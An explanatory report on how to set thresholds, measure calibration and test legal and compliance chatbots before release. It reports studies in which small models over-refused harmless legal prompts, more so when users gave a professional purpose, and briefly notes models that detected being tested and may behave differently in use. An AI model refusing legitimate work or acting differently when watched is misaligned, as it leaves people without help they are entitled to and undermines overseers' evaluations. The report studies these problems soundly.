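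Sometimes a wrong "not allowed" is the worse error. Suppose someone asks whether there is still time to appeal against a judgment. A wrong "yes" might cost them $500 in fees and wasted effort, while a wrong "no" might lose them a claim worth $20,000. The system should therefore treat the appeal as open if the probability that it is open exceeds 500 ÷ 20,500, or about 0.024, and mention the doubt.

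In compliance screening, the share of firms that are non-compliant matters as much as the harm each type of error causes. Suppose a system screens 10,000 firms, of which 500 (5%) are non-compliant. If it wrongly clears 4% of the non-compliant firms and wrongly blocks 3% of the compliant ones, it clears 20 firms it should have blocked and blocks 285 it should have cleared.

| | Cleared | Blocked | Total |
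|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant firms | 9,215 | 285 | 9,500 |
| Non-compliant firms | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| Total | 9,235 | 765 | 10,000 |

Of the 765 blocked firms, 285 (37%) were compliant. The system rarely blocks a compliant firm, but there are 19 compliant firms for every non-compliant one, so even a small error rate wrongly blocks many of them. An official who treats a block as proof of a violation would be wrong more than a third of the time.

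At the café owner's costs, the 20 wrong clearances cost $180,000 and the 285 wrong blocks cost $285,000, even though each wrong block costs less. Reviewing all 765 blocked firms at $300 each would cost $229,500 and save the $285,000. Reviewing all the cleared firms would cost nearly $2.8 million to prevent $180,000 in losses, so reviewing cleared firms would make sense only if the system could pick out the few doubtful ones.

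These proportions depend on what share of the screened firms are non-compliant. If 1% were non-compliant and the error rates stayed the same, 76% of blocked firms would be compliant. At 20% non-compliance, the figure would be 11%. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting a probability when the base rate changes, assuming the compliant and non-compliant firms are each otherwise like those before.

The adjustment is easier to follow with odds. Suppose a chatbot gives a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, that an activity is lawful, and it learned from questions of which 80% concerned lawful activities (4 to 1). Owners then use it only when they have a doubt, and only 40% of their questions concern lawful activities (2 to 3). The base-rate odds are six times lower, so the odds for this activity should fall from 9 to 1.5, a probability of 0.6, but the chatbot will keep reporting 0.9 unless someone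 makes the correction.

If passing an incompetent candidate does four times as much harm as failing a competent one, the pass mark should be the lowest score at which at least 80% of candidates are competent. Examining bodies can't observe competence directly, so they have to estimate that percentage by judgement.

Resits also affect how much harm each kind of error does. A competent candidate who fails can usually sit the exam again, so a wrong fail often delays a career by months rather than ending it. But incompetent candidates can resit too, and if each sitting wrongly passes 10% of them and attempts are independent, about 27% will have passed after three attempts.

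In exams, the equivalent of a review is having a second marker check scripts near the pass mark or, as in Texas's school tests, scripts that a marking program is unsure about. The second marker can correct the mark, but can't tell whether a candidate whose correct mark is 66 would be safe with clients. Assuming a perfect reviewer is therefore less reasonable here than for a question about pavement tables, which the city's rules answer.

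### What a refusal costs

A count of false answers omits refusals, but refusals also have a downside, and its size depends on what happens next. A refusal is as burdensome as a review if the chatbot passes the question to someone who can answer it, but as harmful as a false negative if the person gives up a lawful plan.

Suppose half of the people who are refused an answer pay $300 for advice and the other half give up. At p = 0.95, a refusal has an expected cost of 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 0.95 × 1,000 = $625. The expected cost is $450 for answering "allowed", $950 for answering "not allowed", and $300 for a proper review. In this example, refusing without handing the question over is the second-worst of the four choices.

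Models may refuse legitimate requests because the subject sounds dangerous, even when the law is clear. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026), by Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, tested for such refusals. Criminal lawyers have to read and write about violence and sexual offences, and many keep client material on their own computers, so the study used four small models that run there. Each model received 200 harmless but harmful-sounding prompts on each of five topics. It received every prompt alone and with three different introductions, in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer, claimed to work for a national supreme court, or tried to switch off the model's restrictions.

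Explaining a professional purpose made refusals 2 to 20 times as common. Apertus, a Swiss model, refused 4 of the 200 English prompts on sexual topics without an introduction and 34 when the user claimed to be a defence lawyer. Llama 3.1 refused 17 of the French versions without an introduction and 112 when the user claimed to work for the court. For Apertus and Google's Gemma 4, claiming to be a lawyer or court official led to more refusals than trying to switch off the restrictions. The effect was much weaker in German, and Qwen 3 hardly ever refused.

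Kucherenko and colleagues detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, which misses indirect ones. They also tried 30 real legal documents, on which Llama's refusals in English rose from 3 to 16, but that sample is too small for reliable conclusions. The study covers only small models, so it provides no refusal rate for the large commercial chatbots. It still gives a firm a reason to test a system with the introductions its own staff would write.

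These refusals also affect some types of case more than others. If an assistant helps with fraud but declines to work on sexual offences, lawyers handling sexual offence cases lose time, and so do their clients. An average refusal rate over all cases would not show this difference.

### Measuring calibration

The threshold and the review band work only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that predictions it gives a 90% probability are right 90% of the time. Testers measure this by grouping cases by the probability the system gave and comparing that probability with how often the predictions in each group were right. Here is an invented test of 1,000 enquiries.

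| System's probability of "allowed" | Enquiries | Share that the law allowed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 86% | 9 points |
| 75% | 300 | 70% | 5 points |
| 55% | 100 | 60% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

(600 × 9 + 300 × 5 + 100 × 5) ÷ 1,000 = 7.4 points, or 0.074

Most of this calibration error, although it looks small, is in the top group, where it does the most harm. With a threshold of 0.9 and no reviewer, the system answers "allowed" to all 600 enquiries in that group. If the stated 95% were correct, this would cost an average of $450 per enquiry. At the actual 86%, it costs $1,260, whereas answering "not allowed" would cost $860.

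A low calibration error doesn't make a system useful. If the law allows 80% of activities, a program that gives every activity an 80% chance of being lawful is perfectly calibrated but can't tell lawful activities from unlawful ones. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, found a similar problem in Jais, a small model built for Arabic. After a statistical correction, its calibration error on Arabic medical questions was only 0.042, but its confidence was near the level of blind guessing for almost every question.

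The Brier score reflects both accuracy and calibration. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. An answer given at 90% scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the Brier score to evaluate 15 leading models on 200 unpublished questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its true chance of being right. The questions covered mathematics, spatial reasoning, looking up words and things nobody could know, so the results don't measure how often models are wrong in legal advice.

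Calibration also has to match the decision at hand. If a system fills in a compliance form with 20 answers, each independently 99% likely to be right, the whole form has only about an 82% chance of being right. A firm that submits the form as one document needs the 82% figure.

### How models' confidence compares with their accuracy

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to give the probability that each of their answers was correct. The probabilities averaged 88%, but 79% of the answers were correct. The gap depended on difficulty. The models were underconfident on easy science questions and overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, which require no knowledge of law. They solved 58.6% of these puzzles.

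In another test, where the models had to guess how long a person would live, they gave their hardest guesses a 34.2% chance of being right when the true chance was 9.6%. This overconfidence is a problem for a decision aid, which uses confidence mainly to pick out the hard questions. Models built to reason at length did better on this test, with an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the rest.

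The evidence on legal questions is thinner. For *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), John, Singh and Panachakel wrote 60 scenarios on Indian contract law and asked three chatbots for a verdict on each and a confidence from 1 to 10. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or 10 in 4 of the 60 cases (6.7%), Perplexity in 9 (15.0%) and Meta AI in 19 (31.7%). All three did worst on ten scenarios about a law that changed in 2018, where ChatGPT got 70% right and Meta AI 50%.

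This count doesn't measure calibration, because it ignores the correct answers. A chatbot that gave 9 out of 10 every time and got 6.7% of cases wrong would have the same rate as ChatGPT but would be slightly underconfident. Meta AI's result is stronger evidence of overconfidence, since its average confidence was 9.1 and it got at least 19 of the 60 cases wrong. John and colleagues told the chatbots to act as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which may have raised their stated confidence.

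Besides asking a model how sure it is, a tester can use software to read the probability the model assigns to each option before it writes anything. Mariya did this for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on 2,816 English medical exam questions. Qwen gave more than 99% to its chosen option on 69% of the questions, and about a third of those answers were wrong. Mariya then fitted a single number on half of the questions and used it to scale down the confidence on the rest, which reduced the calibration error from about 0.39 to 0.07. This makes the percentages more accurate but doesn't correct any wrong answers.

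### Answering fewer questions

A system that can rank its answers by confidence can answer only the questions it is most sure about. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. When Qwen answered all of Mariya's English questions, its selective risk was 43.9%. When it answered only the 20% it was most confident about, the risk fell to 9.8%. Four in five questions would then go to a person, and nearly one in ten of Qwen's answers would still be wrong.

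*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) shows that risk falls steadily as coverage falls if answers with higher confidence are more likely to be right. If a system's most confident answers relied on a repealed law, its risk would rise as it answered fewer questions. Because risk changes with coverage, a vendor's risk figure means little without the coverage at which the vendor measured it.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) combines the two in a score that depends on the chosen threshold t:

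Score = ((1 − t) × correct answers − t × wrong answers) ÷ all questions

At t = 0.9, a correct answer scores 0.1, a wrong answer scores −0.9 and abstaining scores 0, which matches the café owner's ratio of 9 to 1. A system that answers all of 100 questions and gets 88 right averages −0.02 per question, which is worse than never answering. A system that answers only 60 of the 100 and gets 57 right averages 0.03. An ordinary accuracy test would rank the first system higher because it got 88 questions right and the second got 57.

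Demir's study applies this to current models, using passages from US court opinions. Each passage had the holding (what the cited case decided) removed, and models had to choose the right one from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, the list didn't include the right holding, so the correct answer was "none". The six ordinary language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of these questions. Jev had the lowest rate, 30%. The firm TypeSafe released this model in September 2026, and it returns a probability for each option instead of text.

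Jev was more cautious, but it also wrongly chose "none" on 26.2% of the questions that did have a right answer, compared with 4.2% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The study's figures also imply that, over all the questions, both models picked a wrong holding about equally often, in roughly 18% to 19% of cases. Jev chose more wrong holdings than Gemini when the right one was listed, which cancelled out about three-quarters of the benefit of its caution.

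Combining models worked better. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when a second model, Perplexity's pplx-decider, agreed with it, and sent the rest to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions, and the remaining errors were ones that both models made. Unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. At those rates, the combination is worthwhile if a wrong citation does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as an unnecessary review, which nearly any lawyer would accept. The real review workload would be higher than 12.7%, because that figure leaves out questions that the system was right to send to a person.

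When a wrong citation was counted as ten times as bad as an unnecessary review, the best policy for most pairs of models sent over half of the questions to a person and reduced wrong citations to about 2% or less. Demir argues that the lawyer or firm using the tool, not its vendor, should choose between such settings. That is reasonable where the lawyer bears the consequences, though a client may want a say.

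### Harms to different people

The cost threshold puts every harm on one scale. This is easiest to defend for the café owner, who bears most of the loss either way and can decide how much risk she wants. With a pass mark, the two errors harm different people. A wrong pass harms a client whom an incompetent practitioner injures, and a wrong fail harms a candidate who loses a year's income. Setting the ratio at 4 to 1 treats harm to four such candidates as equal to harm to one such client. Critics of this kind of calculation object that the two losses have no common unit, and that a gain to one person doesn't compensate another.

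An examining body or regulator can avoid putting a price on an injury by setting a limit on one error rate and then making the other as low as possible. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar task for systems that may abstain, which must answer as many questions as possible while keeping risk within a limit. Developers use test data to choose the threshold, leaving a margin for chance.

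Suppose the compliance screen can run at three settings, again with 500 non-compliant firms and 9,500 compliant ones.

| Setting | Non-compliant firms cleared | Compliant firms blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50 (10%) | 95 (1%) |
| Middle | 20 (4%) | 285 (3%) |
| Strict | 5 (1%) | 1,140 (12%) |

A regulator willing to miss at most 5% of violators would choose the middle setting, because it blocks fewer compliant firms than the other setting that meets that limit. If the limit were 1%, the regulator would have to choose the strict setting.

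Setting a ceiling still involves a trade-off. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one stops 15 more violators and blocks 855 more compliant firms, or 57 for each additional violator stopped. A regulator that lowers its ceiling from 5% to 1% accepts that exchange, even if it hasn't calculated the ratio. But a ceiling is easier to debate in public than a price, and it guards against the risk that many small savings will justify any number of serious harms under the cost rule. A regulator can use both methods by setting the ceiling first and then calculating the trade-off it implies.

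Whether a ceiling limits errors as a share of clearances or as a share of violators matters as much as its level. At the middle setting, only 20 of the 9,235 cleared firms are non-compliant, so an operator could truthfully report that 99.8% of its clearances are correct. That would satisfy a 1% ceiling on errors among clearances, even though 4% of violators are cleared.

A system can also stay within an error limit without being much use. Mariya tested a method that gives a set of possible answers instead of one. It kept the chance of leaving out the right answer at about 10% in every setting tested. But on the English questions, Qwen's sets contained 2.5 of the four options on average, and a quarter of them contained all four.

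That guarantee, like most ceilings, also holds only on average. Suppose 90% of applicants write in their first language, and a screen wrongly refuses 2% of them and 12% of the others. Its overall rate is 3%, which meets a 3% ceiling even though the smaller group's rate is four times as high. Protecting each group requires a separate ceiling for each and enough test cases from each to check it.

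## How much testing is needed before use

A regulator that caps a system's error rate needs a test that can show whether the system stays under the cap. The relevant rate covers all the questions users will ask, but a test contains only some of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats test questions as a sample from a larger, unseen population. The score is then an estimate, and the number of questions largely determines how far it may be from the true value.

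### A test without errors

Suppose a licensing chatbot answers n questions, drawn at random from those that users ask, and gets every one right. If its true error rate is p, each answer is right with probability 1 − p, so a faultless run of n answers has probability (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, testers rule out any error rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

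p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for all but very short tests this is roughly 3 ÷ n.

| Faultless answers | Error rate they support, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | below 13.9% |
| 68 | below 4.3% |
| 299 | below 1% |
| 2,995 | below 0.1% |

Bedi and colleagues used 68 medical questions to test what models do when the right option is missing. A model with a perfect score on that test might still get about 4% of such questions wrong.

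The 95% describes the method rather than the particular chatbot. If an office tested many chatbots with a true error rate of exactly 1%, about one in twenty would answer all 299 questions correctly. The bound applies only to the kind of question tested.

### When the test finds errors

One wrong answer raises the bound considerably. With a single error, testers rule out the rates at which a test would rarely produce one error or none, so the bound is the solution of

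(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

The same reasoning extends to more errors.

| Errors in the test | Questions needed to support "below 1%" | Bound if the test has 299 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 473 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 628 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 773 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 3.5% |

The office has to choose a row before the test starts. Suppose it plans 299 questions, finds one error and adds another 174 to reach 473. The second chance to pass raises the probability that a chatbot with a true error rate of exactly 1% will pass from 5% to about 7.6%, and each further extension raises it again.

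A short test also rejects many good systems. A chatbot that is wrong only 0.5% of the time has a 22% chance of answering 299 questions without an error. If the test has 1,049 questions and allows five errors, the chatbot's chance of passing is about 57%. Working out such chances in advance is called power analysis. NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on AI measurement, recommends using power analysis to decide the number of questions (*Best Practice*, 2026).

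For a system with many errors, an interval is more informative than a single bound. In the Colombian benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 0.905 of the 305 multiple-choice questions correctly, which is 276. The Wilson interval, which Manrique and colleagues also use, contains every true accuracy p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score:

|0.905 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ 305)

Solving for p gives a range from 0.867 to 0.933, so the model's error rate on questions of this kind could be from 6.7% to 13.3%. A firm could not rely on this test to promise at most one wrong answer in ten, even though the model scored above 90%. The range accounts only for chance in which questions were on the test, and errors in the answer key add to the uncertainty.

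A simpler formula puts the observed score, rather than p, under the square root. It is unreliable for very high scores. It gives a standard error of zero after a perfect score, which wrongly implies certainty that the system never errs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals of this type for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

### Separate samples for separate claims

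If a tenth of real enquiries are tricky, a random sample of 299 contains about 30 tricky ones. Even if the chatbot answers all 30 correctly, this only supports an error rate below 9.5% on tricky enquiries, so the sample can't show that the chatbot is safe for the people who make them. Supporting an error rate below 1% takes 299 tricky enquiries, all answered correctly.

Each area of law needs its own sample for the same reason. Manrique and colleagues found that the 15 models averaged 0.81 on labour law but 0.71 on both administrative law and procedure. Their benchmark has between 20 and 53 multiple-choice questions per area. A perfect score on the 20 markets law questions would support an error rate below 13.9%, and a perfect score on the 53 administrative law questions would support a rate below 5.5%.

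A false positive (a wrong "allowed") can occur only when the law forbids the act. In the invented test of 100 shop owners, the system wrongly allowed 6 of the 20 forbidden acts, or 30%, but the Wilson interval for that rate runs from about 15% to 52%. If a fifth of enquiries concern forbidden acts, an office needs about 1,500 random enquiries to collect 299 about forbidden acts. It would need fewer enquiries if it deliberately selected forbidden acts and reported the false positive and false negative rates separately.

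Testing ten legal areas, with plain and trick questions and two kinds of error, makes 40 groups. Supporting an error rate below 1% in each group would take 11,960 answers in total, all of them correct. Few licensing offices could write that many questions and check the answers. They can concentrate on the groups where a mistake does the most harm, accept a less strict limit for the others, or not use the system in areas they haven't tested.

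An office that opens its chatbot one area at a time also runs a greater risk that some area will pass its test by luck. If the true error rate is exactly 1% in each of ten areas, each area has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one does is about 40%. The office can avoid this by requiring every area to pass before it opens any of them.

### Near-duplicate questions

Ten questions that ask about the same permit for a bakery, a florist and eight other shops are not ten independent tests, because a model that has the rule wrong will probably fail most of them. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

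Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of questions from each source, such as one rule, and ρ (rho) measures how similar the results from one source are, with 0 meaning unrelated and 1 meaning identical. Dividing the total number of questions by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent questions.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small model on school mathematics problems generated from templates, each with many variants. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across draws of questions. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The estimated correlation between variants of the same template (ρ) was 0.74, which gives a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, so the 100 problems were worth about 13 independent ones.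 For this design, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. Widening them by a factor of √7.66, or about 2.8, brought that share close to 95%.

The loss was much smaller for programming tasks from the same software project, where ρ was about 0.04. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. Neither result concerns law, but rewordings of one licensing rule are probably more like the mathematics variants. An office can estimate ρ from a pilot with several questions on each rule. Rewordings can still show whether a chatbot changes its answer with the phrasing, but each one counts as less than a full question.

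Qiu also describes a mistake in the first version of the analysis. The pilot and the final test used different templates, but most of the original questions behind those templates appeared in both. A licensing office would make the same mistake if it adjusted its prompt using one version of a scenario and then tested the chatbot on another version of the same scenario.

### Choosing when a system should abstain

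Conformal risk control uses data to choose the confidence threshold below which a system abstains. It requires a finished system, a confidence score for every answer, a limit on errors, and calibration questions with verified answers that nobody used to build or tune the system.

Suppose an office wants at most 2% of all enquiries to get a wrong answer, and has 999 calibration questions. It runs the system on all of them and marks each answer right or wrong. For every possible threshold, it counts the wrong answers that the system would have given at or above that confidence. It then chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies

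(wrong answers given + 1) ÷ (999 + 1) ≤ 0.02

This allows up to 19 wrong answers. With the invented results below, the threshold is 0.90.

| Confidence needed to answer | Questions answered | Wrong answers given | Share of all questions | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 400 | 4 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| 0.95 | 600 | 11 | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| 0.90 | 750 | 19 | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 0.80 | 880 | 37 | 3.7% | 4.2% |
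| None | 999 | 70 | 7.0% | 7.0% |

The added 1 stands for the next enquiry, whose outcome nobody knows yet. If the office did know it, it could choose the lowest threshold that gives at most 20 wrong answers among all 1,000 questions. The next enquiry is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its chance of being answered wrongly would be at most 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The threshold the office actually chose is at least as strict, because it allows for the next answer being wrong, so the actual chance is also at most 2%.

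This guarantee holds on average over possible sets of calibration questions and future enquiries, so an office with an unlucky set may choose a threshold with a true rate above 2%. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), on systems that turn questions into database queries, distinguishes this average guarantee from that of learn-then-test, a method that keeps the risk under the limit with a high, stated probability.

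The 2% is a share of all enquiries, including those that went to a person. Someone who has received an answer cares more about the share of answers that are wrong, which is 2.5% at the chosen threshold. That share is harder to control. As the threshold falls, the number of wrong answers can only rise, but their share can go up and down, so an office that picks the lowest threshold that looks safe may have picked one where the share was low by chance. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed a case in which an earlier method broke its own limit in this way.

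An alternative method uses one set of questions to propose thresholds and a second to certify one of them as safe with a margin to spare. It may then use a third set to lower that threshold by a limited number of steps. If no threshold passes, the system abstains on every question. The certificate is valid with a chosen probability, and when it is valid, the error rate among answers stays within the limit on average. The limit is not guaranteed to hold for the particular threshold the office ends up with, and when the margin is small, the system gains few extra answers.

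A licensing office could also choose a threshold on one set of questions and apply the error bound to fresh ones. If the system answers 299 of the fresh questions at that threshold without a mistake, the office can claim an error rate below 1% on the questions the system answers. If the office tries five thresholds on the same fresh questions, it needs 459 answers without a mistake at the one it chooses, because each threshold tried is another chance to pass by luck.

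No method of choosing a threshold can avoid a minimum number of referrals. Suppose a model is wrong on a share μ of questions and the limit among its answers is α. Even if every question it referred to a person was one it would have got wrong, it would have to refer at least

(μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives a more general version. A model that was wrong 24% of the time when picking out names in text had to abstain on at least 15.6% of cases to meet a 10% error limit. To keep errors on the Colombian questions to at most 1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have to refer at least 8.6% of them to a person, and more in practice, because its confidence would not perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones.

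All these guarantees assume that future enquiries could have come from the same pool as the calibration questions. A new group of users with harder questions breaks that assumption, as does a new law. Suppose an amendment meant that 30 of the 731 right answers given at the 0.90 threshold were now wrong. The system would then give 49 wrong answers to the 999 questions, or 4.9%, and its confidence scores would be the same as before, so they wouldn't reveal the change. The guarantee also depends on what the office counts as an error. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) leaves the rule for an acceptable answer to whoever applies the method. If that rule accepts answers that omit an exception, the guarantee doesn't cover omitted exceptions.

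### A sequence of tests

Official guidance covers parts of a full test sequence, and all of it is voluntary. Besides NAAIMES, the main sources are the US standards institute NIST and the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) from IMDA, a Singapore government agency. NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 87 papers and workshops with practitioners. NIST is also piloting ARIA, a programme that includes tests with human users in realistic conditions, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. The sequence below combines these sources with steps that follow from the statistics.

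| Step | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh questions with a verified answer key | Error rate for each kind of question | NAAIMES for a separate final set; having two experts answer independently is inference |
| Repeated runs | Whether answers change from run to run | NAAIMES |
| Comparison with qualified people | Whether the system does better than the present service | NAAIMES, where it suits the purpose |
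| Silent trial | Error rate on real enquiries | Inference |
| Limited release | What happens when people use the answers | Inference, with some support from ARIA's field tests |
| Monitoring | Whether the error rate stays the same | IMDA; Rao and colleagues |
| Retesting after a change | Whether earlier results still hold | IMDA for retesting; the list of triggers is inference |

Before testing, IMDA asks organisations to decide which risks matter and what results would be good enough. It sets no universal pass mark, because a medical diagnosis tool needs more accuracy than a general enquiry service. It also asks them to test the whole application first and then its parts. A licensing office should test the chatbot that applicants will use, including its retrieval software, rather than rely on a score for the model inside it.

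NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of the fresh questions to adjust prompts and settings, and keeping 20% to 30% for the final test. It describes adjusting a system on the same questions used to produce the reported result as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The percentages are only a rule of thumb. An office that keeps 200 of its 1,000 questions for the final test can show, at best, that the error rate is below 1.5%, so it should first work out how many questions the final test needs and then use the rest for adjustments. If a language model marks the answers, NAAIMES recommends that people check a representative sample of its marks.

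A model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. NAAIMES adds that answers vary even with the random element in the model's choice of words switched off. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one time in five, a single run has a 20% chance of revealing the fault, and five runs have a 67% chance. But running 299 questions five times is not equivalent to testing 1,495 different questions, because the runs are near-duplicates of each other. For dangerous errors, it is safest to count a question as failed if any run fails.

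Qualified staff should answer the same questions as the system under their normal working conditions, and the markers shouldn't know which answers came from the system. Only the questions that one side gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. Suppose that of 300 questions, the system alone fails 12 and the staff alone fail 20. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur more than one time in five, so the result doesn't establish that the system is better. Manrique and colleagues applied this kind of comparison, called McNemar's test, to the Colombian results. Gemini 3.1 Pro was reliably ahead of the other 14 models, but they found no reliable difference between Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2.

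In a silent trial, the system answers real enquiries while staff handle them as usual, and neither staff nor users see its output. This tests the system on the office's real mix of plain and tricky questions, which no published test provides. Suppose the system and the staff agree on 1,900 of 2,000 enquiries. An expert examines the 100 disagreements and finds the system wrong in 40. The system and the staff can also make the same mistake, so the expert checks 299 randomly chosen agreements and finds no errors. At 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of the agreements are wrong, which adds at most 19 errors and brings the total to at most about 59 of the 2,000 enquiries, or 3%.

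Nobody acts on the answers in a silent trial, so finding out what people do with them requires a limited release, perhaps for one type of licence, with a person approving each answer before it goes out. Such a release will often be too small to reveal rare errors. If one answer in 2,000 causes serious harm, 500 enquiries have only a 22% chance of including such an answer. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 6,000 enquiries.

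### Monitoring and retesting

Once the system is in general use, someone has to keep checking a random sample of its answers. Suppose the true error rate at launch is 1%, and a reviewer checks 100 answers a week and raises an alarm at four or more errors. Chance alone would cause about one false alarm a year. If the error rate rose to 5%, the check would have a 74% chance of catching it in the first week. If it only doubled to 2%, the chance would be 14% a week, and finding the rise would take about seven weeks on average. An office that can't accept that delay needs a larger sample.

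Random checks work poorly for sudden changes with a known date, such as a new statute. The office can prepare questions about the new statute and run them on the day it takes effect. It should also rerun questions on related rules, since retrieval software may fetch the new text for questions the statute doesn't govern.

A change of model calls for a complete retest. GPT-5 scored much higher on one of Ul Haq and Cabot's exams after a light update, and another update could as easily lower a score. Capabilities can also change without an update from the developer. NAAIMES warns that they can differ materially when different companies run the same model, and advises testers to record the exact version, the provider and all settings. Without that record, an office can't tell whether its test results apply to the system it is now using. A new prompt also calls for a complete retest, because prompts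 affect when a system refuses and how it handles false premises.

The old test questions are useful for comparing the two versions, but if the team has studied its earlier failures and corrected them, a new error bound requires fresh questions. An office that updates its chatbot every month and wants to keep claiming an error rate below 1% would need nearly 3,600 new questions a year with verified answers, and more if the chatbot gets any wrong. Keeping each version longer may be cheaper, but security fixes and changes in the law limit how long an office can do so.

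### What no fixed test covers

Rao and colleagues object that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, while real users and conditions vary in ways that testers can't list beforehand. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in use. NIST acknowledges in its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that automated tests cannot meet every objective. The error bounds are also limited, because they allow for chance in the choice of questions but not for a kind of question that nobody thought to include.

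Monitoring samples the questions people ask in practice, so it can reveal a type of enquiry that the test left out or a rule that changed without anyone telling the office. It cannot replace testing, because it finds an error only after a user has received the answer. Finding a wrong appeal deadline a week later may not help the person who missed it. Monitoring also needs qualified reviewers, and Rao and colleagues report that validated methods are scarce and that practitioners have not settled on how often to monitor. Their evidence covers what practitioners find difficult, but not how many errors monitoring catches.

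The harder a mistake is to undo, the more of the evidence an office has to gather before release. The office can also make real use more like the test by letting the chatbot answer only the kinds of question it was tested on and sending the rest to staff. The software that sorts the questions then needs its own test, because if it wrongly lets a question through, the chatbot will answer a kind of question it wasn't tested on.

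## How many errors human reviewers catch

An office that has its staff review a chatbot's answers relies on the staff to notice mistakes. Reviewers miss some wrong answers and overturn some right ones, so the review has two error rates of its own.

### When a review adds errors

Suppose a chatbot drafts 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong answers but also changes 1% of the right ones to wrong ones. The reviewer fixes 30 errors, misses 20 and adds about 10 (1% of 950), so about 30 answers are wrong after the review. If only 10 drafts had been wrong, the same reviewer would have missed 4 errors and added about 10, leaving about 14 wrong answers, more than before the review.

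The general formula is

Error rate after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of drafts that are wrong, c is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer catches, and f is the share of right drafts that the reviewer overturns. The review reduces the number of errors only when e × c is larger than (1 − e) × f, which means

e > f ÷ (c + f)

For this reviewer, the break-even point is 0.01 ÷ 0.61, or about 1.6%. A reviewer who improves a weak chatbot's output may therefore make a strong chatbot's output worse. An office that switches to a better model also has to measure its reviewers again, especially as the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

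The formula assumes that a reviewer who rejects a wrong answer replaces it with the right one. That holds for yes-or-no questions, but a reviewer who rejects a wrong deadline may supply another wrong one.

It also counts all errors equally. Suppose all 1,000 drafts are "allowed", 10 of them wrongly, and a wrong "allowed" costs $9,000 while a wrong "not allowed" costs $1,000, as for the café owner. If review leaves 4 wrong "allowed" answers and introduces about 10 wrong "not allowed" ones, the number of errors rises from 10 to about 14, but their total cost falls from $90,000 to about $46,000. At $300 a review, though, checking all 1,000 drafts costs $300,000, far more than it saves, so the office would have to choose which answers to review.

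### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against the evidence, lowers the share of errors that reviewers catch. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes two forms it can take. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, as when an official blocks a compliant firm because the software flagged it. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system didn't prompt them to, as when an official overlooks a violation because the software flagged nothing.

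The best-known experiment on commission errors, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image was shown with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

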